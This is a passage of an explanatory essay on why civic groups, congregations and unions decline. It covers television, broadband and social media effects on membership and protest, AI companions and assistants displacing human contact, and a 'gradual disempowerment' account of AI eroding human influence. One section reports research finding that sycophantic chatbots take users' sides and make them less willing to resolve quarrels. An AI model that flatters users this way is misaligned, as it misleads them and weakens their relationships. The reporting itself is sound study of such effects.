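The model relies heavily on the kinds of church that have been shrinking. Most member congregations are Catholic, mainline Protestant (older and generally more liberal denominations, such as the Methodists and Episcopalians) or Black Protestant, and few are white evangelical. Between 2007 and 2023–24, mainline Protestants fell from 18 to 11 percent of adults, and members of historically Black Protestant churches from 7 to 5 percent. Evangelicals fell only from 26 to 23 percent. Coalitions have been recruiting more schools, unions and neighborhood groups, but these often have money troubles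 too.

### Secular replacements

There is little evidence that many people who leave a congregation join something else instead. About 29 percent of Americans have no religion, yet only 3 percent of adults told Pew that they take part in any organization for atheists or nonbelievers. Gruber and Hungerman found that after states repealed laws against Sunday shopping, membership of church groups fell while membership of other groups didn't change, so people who spent less time at church don't seem to have joined clubs instead. With data from only ten states, though, they could have missed a small increase in other memberships.

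The best-known attempt to build a secular church is the Sunday Assembly, which two British comedians started in London in 2013. It kept the singing, talks and coffee of a church service but left out religion. It grew to around 70 chapters in several countries by 2016, but had only about 40 by 2019. Volunteers had to find a new hall, speakers and a band, usually without a paid minister or a regular collection to support them.

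Religious groups may also be better at getting people to make sacrifices. The anthropologists Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler studied 83 American communes, mostly from the nineteenth century. Religious communes that demanded more of their members, such as giving up alcohol or certain foods, tended to last longer, but secular communes with stricter rules did not. Ordinary churches ask for much less than a commune, but many members still feel that God expects them to attend, a selective incentive that a hiking club can't offer.

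*Secular Surge* (2021), by Campbell, Geoffrey Layman and John Green, distinguishes people who hold a positive secular outlook, such as a commitment to reason and science, from people who simply have no religion. The committed secularists took part in politics a great deal, while the others took part less than most people. Atheists and agnostics make up 11 percent of adults, and 19 percent describe their religion as "nothing in particular." Many in this larger group have left one institution without joining another.

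### Whose congregations remain

Christian identification has fallen much more among liberals than among conservatives. Between 2007 and 2023–24, the share of self-described liberals who identify as Christian dropped from 62 to 37 percent, while the share among conservatives fell from 89 to 82 percent. The sociologists Michael Hout and Claude Fischer argued in 2002 that politics drove some of the decline in religious identification, because liberals and moderates with weak ties to a church stopped calling themselves religious as religion became linked with conservative causes.

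Congregations also differ in how easily a stranger can join. Two-thirds of Americans who attend services say that most or all of the people there share their race or ethnicity, compared with 78 percent who say the same of the services they attended as children. In the National Congregations Study, the share of congregations in which no racial group makes up more than four-fifths of members rose from 6 percent in 1998 to 16 percent in 2018–19. But some congregations expect newcomers to accept strict teaching on sex and marriage. If one of these has the only large meeting room in town, a gay worker who has lost his job may not feel able to ask to use it.

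## What the internet and social media did to joining and to protest

A worker who doesn't feel welcome in the only church with a meeting room can now use his phone to find people with the same problem in a few minutes and arrange to meet them at the company's gates the next day. The phone also gives him something to do every evening besides going to meetings. The internet could therefore have shrunk clubs and unions while making protests bigger, so lasting membership and short bursts of protest need separate evidence.

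### Television in Javanese villages

Putnam blamed television for perhaps a quarter of the American decline in joining, but people may also watch more television where there are no clubs to go to. Olken (2009), in *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?*, avoided this problem by studying more than 600 villages in rural East and Central Java, Indonesia, where mountains block the signal to some villages but not to others nearby. Excluding two unusual subdistricts, the subdistricts with good and bad reception were broadly similar before private television arrived in the 1990s.

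The average village had 179 groups, or one for every 15 adults. For each extra channel a village could receive, people spent 14 more minutes a day on television and radio, and the village had about 7 percent fewer groups, or roughly 12 fewer in an average village. Neighborhood associations, school committees and savings clubs were among the most affected. People also said they trusted each other less, and they didn't replace the lost groups with informal gatherings. Olken couldn't separate the effects of television and radio, because places with good reception for one usually had it for the other.

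Village government didn't get noticeably worse, however. Every village in the study was building a road with public money and held open meetings to plan the work and check the spending. Where reception was better, fewer people came to the meetings, but just as many spoke, and no more of the money went missing. Perhaps the people who stayed at home wouldn't have spoken anyway. A few active villagers can monitor a road budget, but a strike also needs people who never speak at meetings to take part.

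### Broadband in Britain, Germany and Italy

Engineers laid out Britain's telephone network in the 1930s, when the distance between a house and its local exchange did not affect phone calls. That distance later affected broadband, because the signal fades along copper wire and loses about half its speed in the first two kilometers. *Broadband Internet and social capital* (Geraci, Nardotto and colleagues, 2022) uses these differences in speed to compare people who lived at different distances from their exchange, before and after broadband took off in 2005. It follows nearly 20,000 people, some of them until 2017.

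After 2005, people who lived closer to the exchange became less likely to belong to groups or take part in them. The table shows the change for someone living 1.8 kilometers closer. The last column converts the percentages into points.

| Type of group | Average share taking part | Change | In percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the groups studied | 28.2% | −4.7% | −1.3 |
| Political parties | 2.8% | −19% | −0.5 |
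| Trade unions | 15.4% | −3.6% | −0.6 |
| Voluntary service groups | 5.2% | −10.3% | −0.5 |

Parties and unions each lost about one adult in 200, but the loss seems far larger for parties because they had fewer members to begin with. The union result is the least certain of the four, since a drop that large could appear by chance up to one time in ten. Professional associations, environmental groups and scout groups showed no clear loss. People did not meet their friends or talk to their neighbors less, though these figures stop in 2008, before most Britons had joined a social network.

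Readers should be cautious about this result because having broadband or not can't explain the whole effect. Each extra kilometer from the exchange raised participation by 0.7 points but lowered the share of people who reported having broadband at home by only half a percentage point. Connection speed would have to matter too, perhaps because games and videos are more tempting when they load quickly. Geraci and colleagues found that people closer to the exchange did play more online games and use social media more. They also thought many people didn't know what kind of connection they had.

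In the 1990s the state telephone company laid an advanced optical cable in 213 areas of East Germany. The cable turned out to be incompatible with DSL, which became the standard broadband technology, so many households in those areas went without broadband for years. In *Surfing Alone?*, Bauernschuster, Falck and Woessmann compared these households with others in East Germany and found no sign that broadband had reduced volunteering, political activity or socializing. A combined index of these activities was higher among people with broadband.

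The estimates from the cable accident are imprecise. A second comparison, which followed the same people across Germany from 2001 to 2008, gave more precise ones. People who got broadband volunteered slightly more and went to theaters and cinemas more often, but people whose lives were becoming busier may have been more likely to buy broadband. The telephone company's successor, Deutsche Telekom, partly funded the research.

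*Politics 2.0* (Campante, Durante and Sobbrio, 2018) compared Italian municipalities from 1996 to 2013. To isolate the effect of broadband, it used the differences in supply cost that came from each town's place in the old telephone network. Until 2008, broadband substantially lowered turnout in parliamentary elections. Broadband was also associated with more local protest groups that organized online. After these groups came together in the Five Star Movement, a party that grew out of the comedian Beppe Grillo's blog, the drop in turnout essentially reversed. The paper concludes that the internet's effect depends partly on whether new political groups appear that know how to use it.

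The British and German studies measured different things, which may explain some of their disagreement. British respondents reported whether they belonged to a group or took part in it, while German respondents reported how often they did things such as volunteering. Someone who drops his party membership but helps at the sports club a little more often would count as a loss in the British survey and possibly a gain in the German one.

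Geraci and colleagues point to differences in how people used the internet. In 2005 British users were more likely than Germans to shop and play games online, while Germans were more likely to keep in touch with others and follow public affairs. Germans had also been more active in associations to start with. This explanation is plausible, but the two countries differ in many other ways, and the effect varied even within Germany. Bauernschuster and colleagues found that broadband did not lower turnout in East German towns, but an earlier study found that it had lowered turnout in West Germany.

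### Leaving Facebook and Instagram

Broadband carries everything from banking to films, so these studies can't isolate the effect of social media. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues tested that effect directly by paying American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 congressional elections. This freed about an hour a day, which users spent partly watching television alone and partly with friends and family. They also knew less about the news, and their political views became less polarized.

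Allcott and a larger team, working with Facebook's owner, Meta, repeated the experiment before the 2020 presidential election with about 20,000 Facebook users and 15,000 Instagram users. Those who left their platform for six weeks participated less in politics, mainly because they did less online, such as posting about politics. The researchers found no significant change in turnout.

These experiments probably understate what social media has done to clubs. A woman who leaves Facebook for a month has an extra hour each evening, but her friends are still on their phones and she can't join a bowling league that folded ten years ago. Giving up social media may change people's habits only if their friends give it up too, as with the Hong Kong students who were paid to march. The experiments could also err in the other direction, because a club that announces its meetings only on Facebook would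 lose touch with a member who left.

Leaving social media can cut people's ties to other groups. In 2019 Nejla Asimovic and her colleagues paid people in Bosnia and Herzegovina to leave Facebook during the week that commemorates the Srebrenica genocide. Those who left thought less well of other ethnic groups than those who stayed, though the effect seemed to depend on how ethnically mixed their home area was. Where neighbors all belong to one group, Facebook may be one of the few places to meet people from another.

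Some people may have swapped one kind of membership for another. Niparko (2026), in *Bowling Online*, argues that much of American civil society has moved to the internet. In his survey of 348 people in February 2024, 47 percent said they belonged to an online group, a larger share than belong to any organization in recent government surveys. His definition, though, is broad enough to include a group for selling used furniture. Niparko also hopes that online groups will give people in rural areas more chances to take part. But by his scores, rural people were no more active online than people in small cities, and less active than people in big ones.

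Before a protest, an online group provides some of what a union local does: a list of members and a place to complain. But it usually collects no dues, so it can't support anyone through a strike, and a company owns the platform where its members meet.

### Seeing who else is going

On December 4, 2011, Russia held a parliamentary election that many voters believed the government had rigged. Large protests followed in Moscow and many other cities. In *Social Media and Protest Participation* (2020), the economists Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova tested whether VK, the country's most popular social network, had led more people to protest.

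Pavel Durov launched VK in 2006 among students at his university in St. Petersburg, and they spread it to friends at home. VK caught on earlier in cities that happened to have sent more students to the university in Durov's years than in the years before or after. The economists used this to separate VK's effect from other differences between cities. They estimated that 10 percent more VK users raised the chance of a protest in a city by about 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by about 19 percent.

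A social network could increase protest by telling people about the fraud or by helping them coordinate. The economists found evidence that it helped them coordinate. VK increased support for the government overall, so it can't have increased protest mainly by turning people against the government. And among cities with the same number of social media users, those whose users were split between VK and Facebook were less likely to have protests. News of fraud can spread on either network, but people on one can't see who on the other is planning to go.

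In Granovetter's threshold model, people join a protest once they see enough others joining, so dividing people between social networks can keep a protest from growing. Suppose 60 people in a town will protest regardless of who else joins, and many others will join only if they see at least 50 people going. If everyone uses the same network, they can all see the 60 names, and the protest grows. If the town is split evenly between two networks, each shows only 30 names, and the others stay home.

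Unlike the Russian protesters, students in Hong Kong stayed home when they expected a bigger crowd, but their march was held every year, while the Russian protests were a reaction to one election. Social networks also show people which of their friends are going, as well as how many strangers are.

In *Liberation Technology* (2020), Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei studied the spread of mobile phones across Africa between 1998 and 2012. They divided the continent into squares about 55 kilometers wide and compared those that got coverage with those that didn't. Phone companies expanded more slowly where frequent lightning damaged their equipment, so part of the difference in coverage was unrelated to politics. Phones led to more protests when the economy was doing badly but made no clear difference in good times, which suggests that they help people act on grievances they already have.

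Manacorda and Tesei found signs that both information and coordination mattered in Africa, unlike in Russia. People with phones responded more to a worsening economy and were also more likely to protest when those around them did. Information may have mattered more there because many Africans had fewer other sources of news than Russians did in 2011.

More protest didn't bring victory in Russia. Vladimir Putin won the presidency again in March 2012, and the authorities later jailed several protesters. The protesters had also organized on VK, a site they didn't own. Durov lost control of it in 2014, after saying he had refused to give the security service data about the organizers of Ukrainian protest groups there.

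### The work that quick mobilization skips

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argues in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) that the months of tedious work once needed to organize a protest, such as arranging buses and arguing about speakers, also taught people to make decisions together and trust each other. When a Facebook event replaces that work, the crowd may be just as large, but its members haven't learned to do either.

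The size of a crowd means less than it used to because the internet has made crowds easier to gather. About 250,000 people came to the March on Washington in 1963, and the organizers had to arrange buses, food and a sound system without email. Politicians could see that people able to do this could probably do other things too, such as get out the vote. A similar crowd today shows that many people are angry, but it is weaker evidence of what they can do next.

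Movements that grow this quickly often run into what Tufekci calls a tactical freeze. They keep repeating the tactic that first brought people together, because they have no accepted way to choose another or to negotiate. One of her main examples is the 2013 occupation of Gezi Park in Istanbul, which began as a protest against a government plan to build over the park. After about two weeks the prime minister, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, met a delegation and offered to wait for a court ruling. People in the park discussed the offer in open forums, but nobody could accept it on behalf of everyone. Many stayed, and the next day the police cleared the park.

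A better-organized movement might not have won much more, since Erdoğan could have broken his promise once the park was empty. Organizations also took part in the Gezi protests, through an umbrella body of more than 100 groups that included professional associations and unions. Protests could spread quickly before the internet too. The sit-ins of 1960 spread within weeks, but local NAACP leaders were there to make deals with the stores. Tufekci's argument may therefore be partly about the decline of older organizations, which once negotiated settlements after fast protests.

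### Online groups that lasted

Two strikes by American teachers in 2018 come close to a test of her argument. Both relied on Facebook groups in states where the law gave teachers no right to strike. In West Virginia, two teachers started a group that soon had more than 20,000 members, but activists also held meetings in person and chose people to speak for individual schools. When union leaders announced a deal and told everyone to go back to work, teachers stayed out until the legislature passed a 5 percent raise. In Oklahoma, a teacher's Facebook group grew to more than 70,000 people. When the union called off the walkout after nine school days, many in the group were angry, but they had no way to continue the walkout themselves.

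Eric Blanc, who reported on the strikes and supported them, argues in *Red State Revolt* (2019) that this difference in organization explains much of the difference in results. But Oklahoma's legislature had approved an average raise of about $6,100 just before the walkout, so the teachers had already won most of what they could expect.

Some online groups have become traditional membership associations. The day after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, Shannon Watts, a mother in Indiana, started a Facebook group to demand stricter gun laws. It became Moms Demand Action, which has chapters in every state. Volunteers learn to testify at hearings, and some have run for office. But the group also joined forces with an organization funded by the billionaire Michael Bloomberg, so its survival doesn't show that a Facebook group can last on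 its members' efforts alone.

Hong Kong's protesters built unions even faster. The 2019 movement had no central leaders and coordinated through an online forum and the messaging app Telegram. Late that year, people in the same occupations began using these channels to form unions. One, for public hospital staff, began among strangers in a chat group and had thousands of members within weeks. In February 2020, about two months after it began, it held a five-day strike to demand that the government close the border with mainland China to keep out the new coronavirus. The government closed most of the crossings, and the members voted not to extend the strike.

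The union dissolved in 2022, as did many of Hong Kong's other independent groups after Beijing imposed a national security law. The hospital workers' quick mobilization had produced an organization, which one might not expect from Tufekci's argument, but a state willing to jail organizers could still close it.

The Five Star Movement lasted the longest. Its supporters arranged local meetings through the website Meetup and later voted online on candidates and policies. It won about a quarter of the vote in 2013, became the largest party in parliament in 2018, and fell to about 15 percent of the vote in 2022. Its members had real votes, but for years a few people controlled its website and name. In 2024 the members voted online to abolish the post that gave Grillo special powers over the party.

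### Youth-led uprisings, 2024 to 2026

In September 2025 Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms that hadn't registered with it. Young people were already angry about corruption and the rich lives of politicians' children, which they had seen online. On September 8 the police shot dead at least 19 protesters. The prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, resigned the next day, while crowds burned the parliament building.

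The protesters then helped choose an interim leader, which Tufekci's argument suggests they would find very hard. More than 100,000 people had joined a server on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, and they used it to debate who should lead an interim government. In a poll there, Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, won about half of some 7,700 votes. The army and the president negotiated with representatives of the protesters, and Karki took office on September 12.

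Nepal had about 30 million people, and anyone with a link could join the server, so the vote gave Karki no clear mandate. The protesters also drew on an existing organization. Hami Nepal, which ran the server, had begun as a relief effort after the 2015 earthquake and already had volunteers, leaders and a reputation. Its role in the protests was similar to that of the CORE chapters in 1960.

Madagascar's uprising a few weeks later went differently. Protests over water and power cuts, organized largely on social media, began in late September. In October an elite army unit sided with the protesters, President Andry Rajoelina fled, and the unit's colonel became president. The young protesters had helped remove a government but had little say over the next one, which is the danger Thaler describes for movements without formal leaders. Unions had joined these protests too, so the presence of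 established organizations didn't prevent it.

In Morocco, people used a Discord server called GenZ 212 to organize protests in many cities for better hospitals and schools. The government promised to spend more on both, but it also arrested large numbers of people, and the protests soon faded. The government could raise spending without a signed agreement, so a movement without negotiators could still win a concession, though it would be harder for it to hold ministers to the promise over several years.

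In 2024 students in Bangladesh protested against a quota for government jobs. The government shut down the internet for several days and killed hundreds of people, but the protests continued, and Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled in August. Some of the student leaders founded their own party in February 2025. A year later it won only a handful of seats in the national election. The Bangladesh Nationalist Party, which has been building local branches since 1978, won the election.

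Serbia's students have kept a movement going much longer without a party. After a canopy at the Novi Sad railway station collapsed in November 2024 and killed 16 people, students occupied their universities. They used social media to call people to protests but made decisions in open meetings at each faculty, where any enrolled student could speak and vote. The prime minister resigned in January 2025, and tens of thousands of people still came to Novi Sad for the anniversary of the collapse that November. The meetings took hours and happened nearly every day, which most people with jobs and children couldn't manage.

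## Whether AI companions and assistants displace the contact that groups live on

Couriers found allies by complaining about their pay on WhatsApp. A courier who makes the same complaint to ChatGPT may get a clear explanation of the pay formula, but he won't find out which other couriers are angry about their pay. This is an example of AI intermediation, in which AI systems come between people or take their place in conversation, advice, work and coordination.

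AI companions and assistants could shrink associations, because people who turn to AI for company, advice or help may ask other people less. They may then make fewer acquaintances, so fewer people are around to invite them to a meeting. Most of the evidence is about whether people turn to AI and whether they then ask other people less.

### Acquaintances and invitations

In a 1973 article, Granovetter argued that weak ties, such as those between acquaintances, carry news from one circle of friends to another. He had interviewed people in a Boston suburb who found jobs through a contact, and most had seen that contact only occasionally or rarely. Someone recruiting for a club also needs acquaintances, because her close friends have probably already joined or refused.

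Verba and his co-authors gave three reasons why people stay out of politics: they can't take part, they don't want to, or nobody asked them. In yearly federal surveys of American volunteers, which ended in 2015, about two in five said they started because someone asked them. About as many approached the organization themselves, so people who get fewer invitations can still join. Recruiters also tend to ask people they expect to say yes, some of whom would have joined anyway.

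### Company and everyday help

In a 2025 national survey cited by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) in *Living with AI Companions*, about three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion, a chatbot that acts as a friend, partner or fictional character. More than half used one at least a few times a month. Twelve percent had turned to one for emotional or mental health support, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

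Some people keep using companions for a long time. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI, a popular companion site, and half had been using it for more than a year. About 12 months later, the researchers reached 439 of them again, and three-quarters of those still used chatbots.

Most people use AI for help more than for company. In a study of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, only 1.9 percent of messages were about relationships or personal reflection. People mostly wanted practical guidance, information or help with writing. If AI draws people away from groups, these everyday requests could matter more than AI companionship because they are so much more common.

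### Loneliness and time with other people

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers came from MIT and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended topics.

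By the end of the study, participants were slightly less lonely on average but also socialized slightly less with other people. Everyone used a chatbot, so the study couldn't separate the chatbot's effect on either change from other causes, such as the season. Discussing personal topics left people slightly lonelier than open-ended conversation did. At average levels of use, people who talked to a chatbot by voice were a little less lonely than those who typed, but this advantage faded among heavier users.

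People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier and socialized less, even after accounting for how lonely and sociable they were at the start. But they chose how long to talk, so a friend moving away during the study, for example, might have made someone both lonelier and more likely to use the chatbot. Average use was also only about five minutes a day, far less than many companion users spend.

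AI companions can make people feel better in the short run. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), Julian De Freitas and his co-authors found that talking to one relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, while watching YouTube didn't help. In a week-long test, loneliness fell most on the first day. The researchers thought feeling heard explained much of the relief. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who chatted with the companion app Replika with others who played word games, but found no significant overall effect on participants' relationships after three weeks.

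Relief from loneliness could raise or lower attendance, which groups depend on. A lonely man who feels better after an evening with an AI companion may have less reason to go to choir practice, or he may feel confident enough to go for the first time.

In the Character.AI survey, people who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people in person. The link was modest, and Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people only once, so they couldn't tell whether chatbots had reduced that time or people who already had less company had turned to chatbots. They also lost 63 percent of their original participants. They point out that if a user withdraws, her friends lose her company, even if they never use a chatbot.

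### Two weeks without an assistant

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of giving up AI, much as earlier experiments had tested giving up Facebook. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. Half, chosen at random, had to give up AI assistants for two weeks, and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services.

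The people who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than the others by about a tenth of a standard deviation, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The difference remained two weeks after the experiment ended. They also reported seeing people in person more often. The number of people they talked to each day rose compared with the other group, and the gap widened over the two weeks.

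About 42 percent of the people who gave up AI for two weeks said their social lives had improved, while a similar share reported little or no change. Only about 8 percent mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking a relative for a recipe. Others said they had fewer distractions or paid more attention during conversations. So AI may displace contact by taking up attention, as a phone does, as well as by answering questions that people would otherwise have asked each other.

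These results are self-reported, and participants knew what they had given up. Twenty-six percent of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14 percent of the two-week group. If the dropouts from the one-day group were unusually sociable, the experiment exaggerated the effect. It also left out people unwilling to give up AI for $40 a week, who may depend on AI the most. Still, the experiment is better evidence than the surveys are that AI assistants reduce contact, because it chose at random who had to stop using AI.

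### Questions that people stopped posting

The clearest measured case of AI replacing exchanges between people is on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Weekly posts there fell from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022. ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, and within six months weekly posts had fallen to about 40,000. At the old rate of decline, a drop of that size would have taken nearly three years.

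To estimate how much of this ChatGPT had caused, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2023) compared Stack Overflow with two programming sites in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was not officially available, and two mathematics sites, because ChatGPT was then bad at mathematics. Relative to those sites, posts on Stack Overflow fell by about 16 percent on average after ChatGPT's release, and by about 25 percent after five months. Readers' votes on new posts hardly changed, which suggests that the lost posts were not only the worst ones.

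Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used an AI system to sort Stack Overflow questions by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total before ChatGPT to about 7 percent three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15 percent to more than half. Because the total was shrinking, this doesn't mean that the number of advanced questions rose.

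Basic questions may matter to a club beyond the answers they get, because they bring members into contact. A new member who asks the treasurer how to claim her bus fare gets to know the treasurer. If she asks an AI assistant instead, she still gets her bus fare but misses that contact. Evidence from Stack Overflow can't show how much this matters, because most people there were strangers who wanted an answer and never expected to meet.

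Reddit, a site made up of discussion groups, has held up much better. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 Reddit communities that give practical advice, on subjects such as law and personal finance, with 90 hobby communities. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, the advice communities had about 5 percent more posts than the comparison would predict. Given the margin of error, a fall of more than 3.4 percent was unlikely.

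Ibrahim and Zaki also ran the same comparison for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. Activity in different kinds of community was already diverging by as much as other researchers had attributed to ChatGPT. Posts in communities for idle curiosity, such as "Explain Like I'm Five," fell by 18 percent after ChatGPT appeared, but they had been falling at that rate for years.

This criticism applies less to Stack Overflow, where posting dropped abruptly after ChatGPT came out. Stack Overflow also discourages chat, while people on Reddit often want to hear from someone who has been through the same thing. The main Reddit comparison ends in May 2023, when far fewer people used AI. By 2024–25 people were posting even more in the advice communities, but Google had begun sending people to Reddit in new ways, so it is hard to tell what effect AI had.

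### Asking colleagues

Gallup found in 2026 that 30 percent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a week. An employee who asks a chatbot for help instead of a colleague avoids possible embarrassment and doesn't owe anyone a favor. But coworkers come to trust each other partly by owing and returning favors, and someone who has helped a colleague with spreadsheets for years finds it easier to ask her to sign a union card.

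Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, gave 248 knowledge workers descriptions of work tasks, some done with AI and some without. The workers said they would be less likely to ask colleagues for help after using AI, especially for brainstorming. The drop was smaller when the AI was used in a shared workspace where colleagues could see it. Non-managers were more affected than managers. These were stated intentions about hypothetical situations, so they don't show how often people would ask colleagues for help in a real office.

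Experiments inside companies haven't directly measured whether AI displaces this contact either. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble worked on a product development task. People working alone with AI did about as well as two-person teams without it. That result might lead managers to stop pairing people up, although the experiment didn't test this. In another experiment, Microsoft gave an AI assistant to some of several thousand workers at dozens of companies. Those who used it spent less time on email, but their time in meetings did not change significantly.

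Chow and colleagues cite research in which people who often used AI at work were lonelier but also helped their colleagues more, apparently because they missed company. If this response is common, workers may make up for some of the contact they lose to AI.

A count of the conversations that chatbots replace also leaves out what people would have learned from each other. A warehouse worker who asks a chatbot whether her employer can make her skip breaks may get a better answer than a coworker could give, but she may not find out that the supervisor makes her coworkers skip breaks too.

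### Flattery and quarrels

Groups also need members to make up after quarrels. Gamson found that protest groups that split were more likely to fail, and a small club may not survive if two members refuse to sit in the same room.

Many people now ask chatbots for advice about arguments with friends and relatives, and chatbots tend to take the user's side. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared a flattering chatbot with one less eager to agree. Participants given a flattering response to a hypothetical conflict were 28 percent less willing to take steps to resolve it. In live conversations, the difference was 10 percent. The flattering chatbot mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may explain the effect.

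Participants also trusted the flattering chatbot more and said they were more likely to use it again, so companies that train chatbots to please users may make the problem worse. However, friends often take one's side too, and the researchers measured how willing people felt to make up, not whether they did.

### Time, practice and translation

AI could also bring more people into groups, most simply by saving them time that they could spend with others. The trial by Zhao and colleagues is some evidence against this. People who gave up AI for two weeks didn't report working longer, and they saw other people more. But those who rely on AI for much of their job might have had to work longer if they had given it up for months.

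Practice with a chatbot may help shy people. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, note that rehearsing a difficult conversation with AI can make a person more confident in the real one. They work at Google, which makes chatbots. A chatbot can also encourage people to see others. In the study by Fang and colleagues, the text version suggested social activities in an average of about 15 percent of its messages and reminded users of the value of human connection in about 23 percent. The companies that build these systems therefore have some control over whether chatbots displace more contact than they encourage.

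But Denton and colleagues also worry about what happens if whole communities take their distress to AI. Public grief and anger can push people to act together, and private comfort could weaken that pressure. They raise this as a possibility and offer no measurements of it. The concern would apply to the laid-off workers in Lexington only if they talked to a chatbot instead of going to the church office, and a worker might do both.

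AI translation could let the English-speaking and Spanish-speaking congregations at the Lexington church talk after a service without waiting for someone bilingual, which might help bridging ties form. AI can also write a club's newsletter or check its accounts, so a group with few willing volunteers might last longer. But shy members often get their first practice at running a group from such chores, and AI would leave fewer for them to do.

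### Measuring membership

None of these experiments recorded whether anyone joined or left an association. The Character.AI survey came closest by asking people whether they felt they belonged in their community. The average score fell from 4.5 in the first survey to 3.8 in the second, but people who were less happy at the start were more likely to answer again, so the fall may mean very little.

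If AI reduced club membership, the effect would be hard to see at first, and a club secretary would probably attribute the loss to something else. Suppose the clubs in a town have 600 members, lose a tenth of them every year and recruit 60 new ones, so membership is steady. If AI cut recruitment by a tenth, to 54 a year, the clubs would have 594 members after one year and about 561 after ten. Membership would eventually settle at 540.

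A longer version of the experiment by Zhao and colleagues could test the missing steps by asking participants how often someone invited them to a group and whether they went. It would need many more people than the 625 in the original. If 5 percent of AI users would normally join a group over three months, and giving up AI raised that to 6 percent, researchers would need around 8,000 people in each half to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

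An experiment on individuals could also miss much of the effect. A worker who gives up AI for three months can ask her coworkers more questions, but they may still take theirs to a chatbot. Researchers could instead give AI assistants to randomly chosen workplaces or student dormitories before the others, then compare how many people in each group joined a union, club or committee. The Hong Kong experiment that varied how many classmates received an offer to march is a useful model.

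## Whether AI would weaken organized resistance to a loss of human influence

A union can keep all its members and still lose its power if their employer stops needing them. This could happen even if chatbots never reduced participation in community groups, and it is close to the center of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

### Institutions that need people

Kulveit and colleagues think people influence economies, cultures and states in two ways. They do it deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and they do it without trying because these systems can't run without them. A café sells the coffee its customers like because they have money to spend, and most of them have it because somebody needs their work. A government that needs skilled taxpayers and willing soldiers has a reason to build schools and to avoid angering too many people. Kulveit and colleagues think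 this unintended influence matters more than votes and strikes, and that people underrate it because they have never lived without it.

AI could erode human influence without any AI system trying to seize power. If keeping its human staff leaves a company with higher costs than a rival that uses AI, the company has to adopt AI too or shrink. Governments face similar pressure from other governments.

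Voters might respond to a loss of economic influence by taxing AI companies and sharing out the money. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could instead reduce people's influence over the state. People who once funded the state through their taxes would depend on its payments, which would give it more leverage over them. AI companies could meanwhile spend their growing profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion.

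All of this assumes that AI keeps improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual accounts of AI risk, points out that several of those accounts share this assumption. If progress stopped while hospitals and warehouses still needed most of their staff, people would keep much of their leverage.

### The loop through groups

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and also have no realistic way to get it back. Unions, congregations and parties have helped people win back influence before, so it matters whether AI would weaken them too. The fear that it would has four steps:

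1. AI takes over work and other roles, so people take part less in the economy, culture and government. Kulveit and colleagues state this outright.
2. People who take part less meet fewer others, and their groups lose members. This step is an addition. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to stand in for coworkers and advisers, but none of their six core claims is about associations.
3. Weaker groups are less able to make companies and governments change course. This is also an addition. Kulveit and colleagues do worry that people will find it harder to coordinate, but they blame the state's growing influence over culture and behavior.
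4. Companies and governments that face less pressure replace people further. Kulveit and colleagues make this point in general terms, without mentioning groups.

Unions lose members almost automatically when jobs disappear. Chatbot experiments have measured how much time people spend with each other, but not whether they leave clubs or congregations. Older evidence comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile mill closed around 1930. Researchers found that many clubs lost members and that villagers borrowed about half as many library books as before, despite having unlimited free time. But the villagers were also very poor, and people who lost their jobs to AI might have higher incomes.

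Even if all four steps are right, participation may stop falling on its own. Suppose AI cuts participation by 10 points, and each point lost weakens groups enough to cause a further loss of 0.3 points. The further losses are 3 points, then 0.9, then 0.27, and so on, for a total fall of about 14 points. If each lost point caused more than one further point of loss, the decline would not stop by itself. Nobody has estimated how much further loss each lost point causes.

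Losing influence can also lead people to join organizations, as when conservatives joined the Tea Party, liberals joined Indivisible and, in 2025, some federal employees joined their unions.

### When the work goes on without the strikers

Suppose 1,000 claims handlers at an insurance company want a raise that would cost it $10 million, and their union can support them through a 30-day strike. If all of them walk out, the company loses $1 million a day, so after ten days the strike has cost it as much as the raise would. If AI can do 80 percent of the work, the company loses only $200,000 a day. It would then take 50 days for the strike to cost as much as the raise, but the union can support the strikers for only 30.

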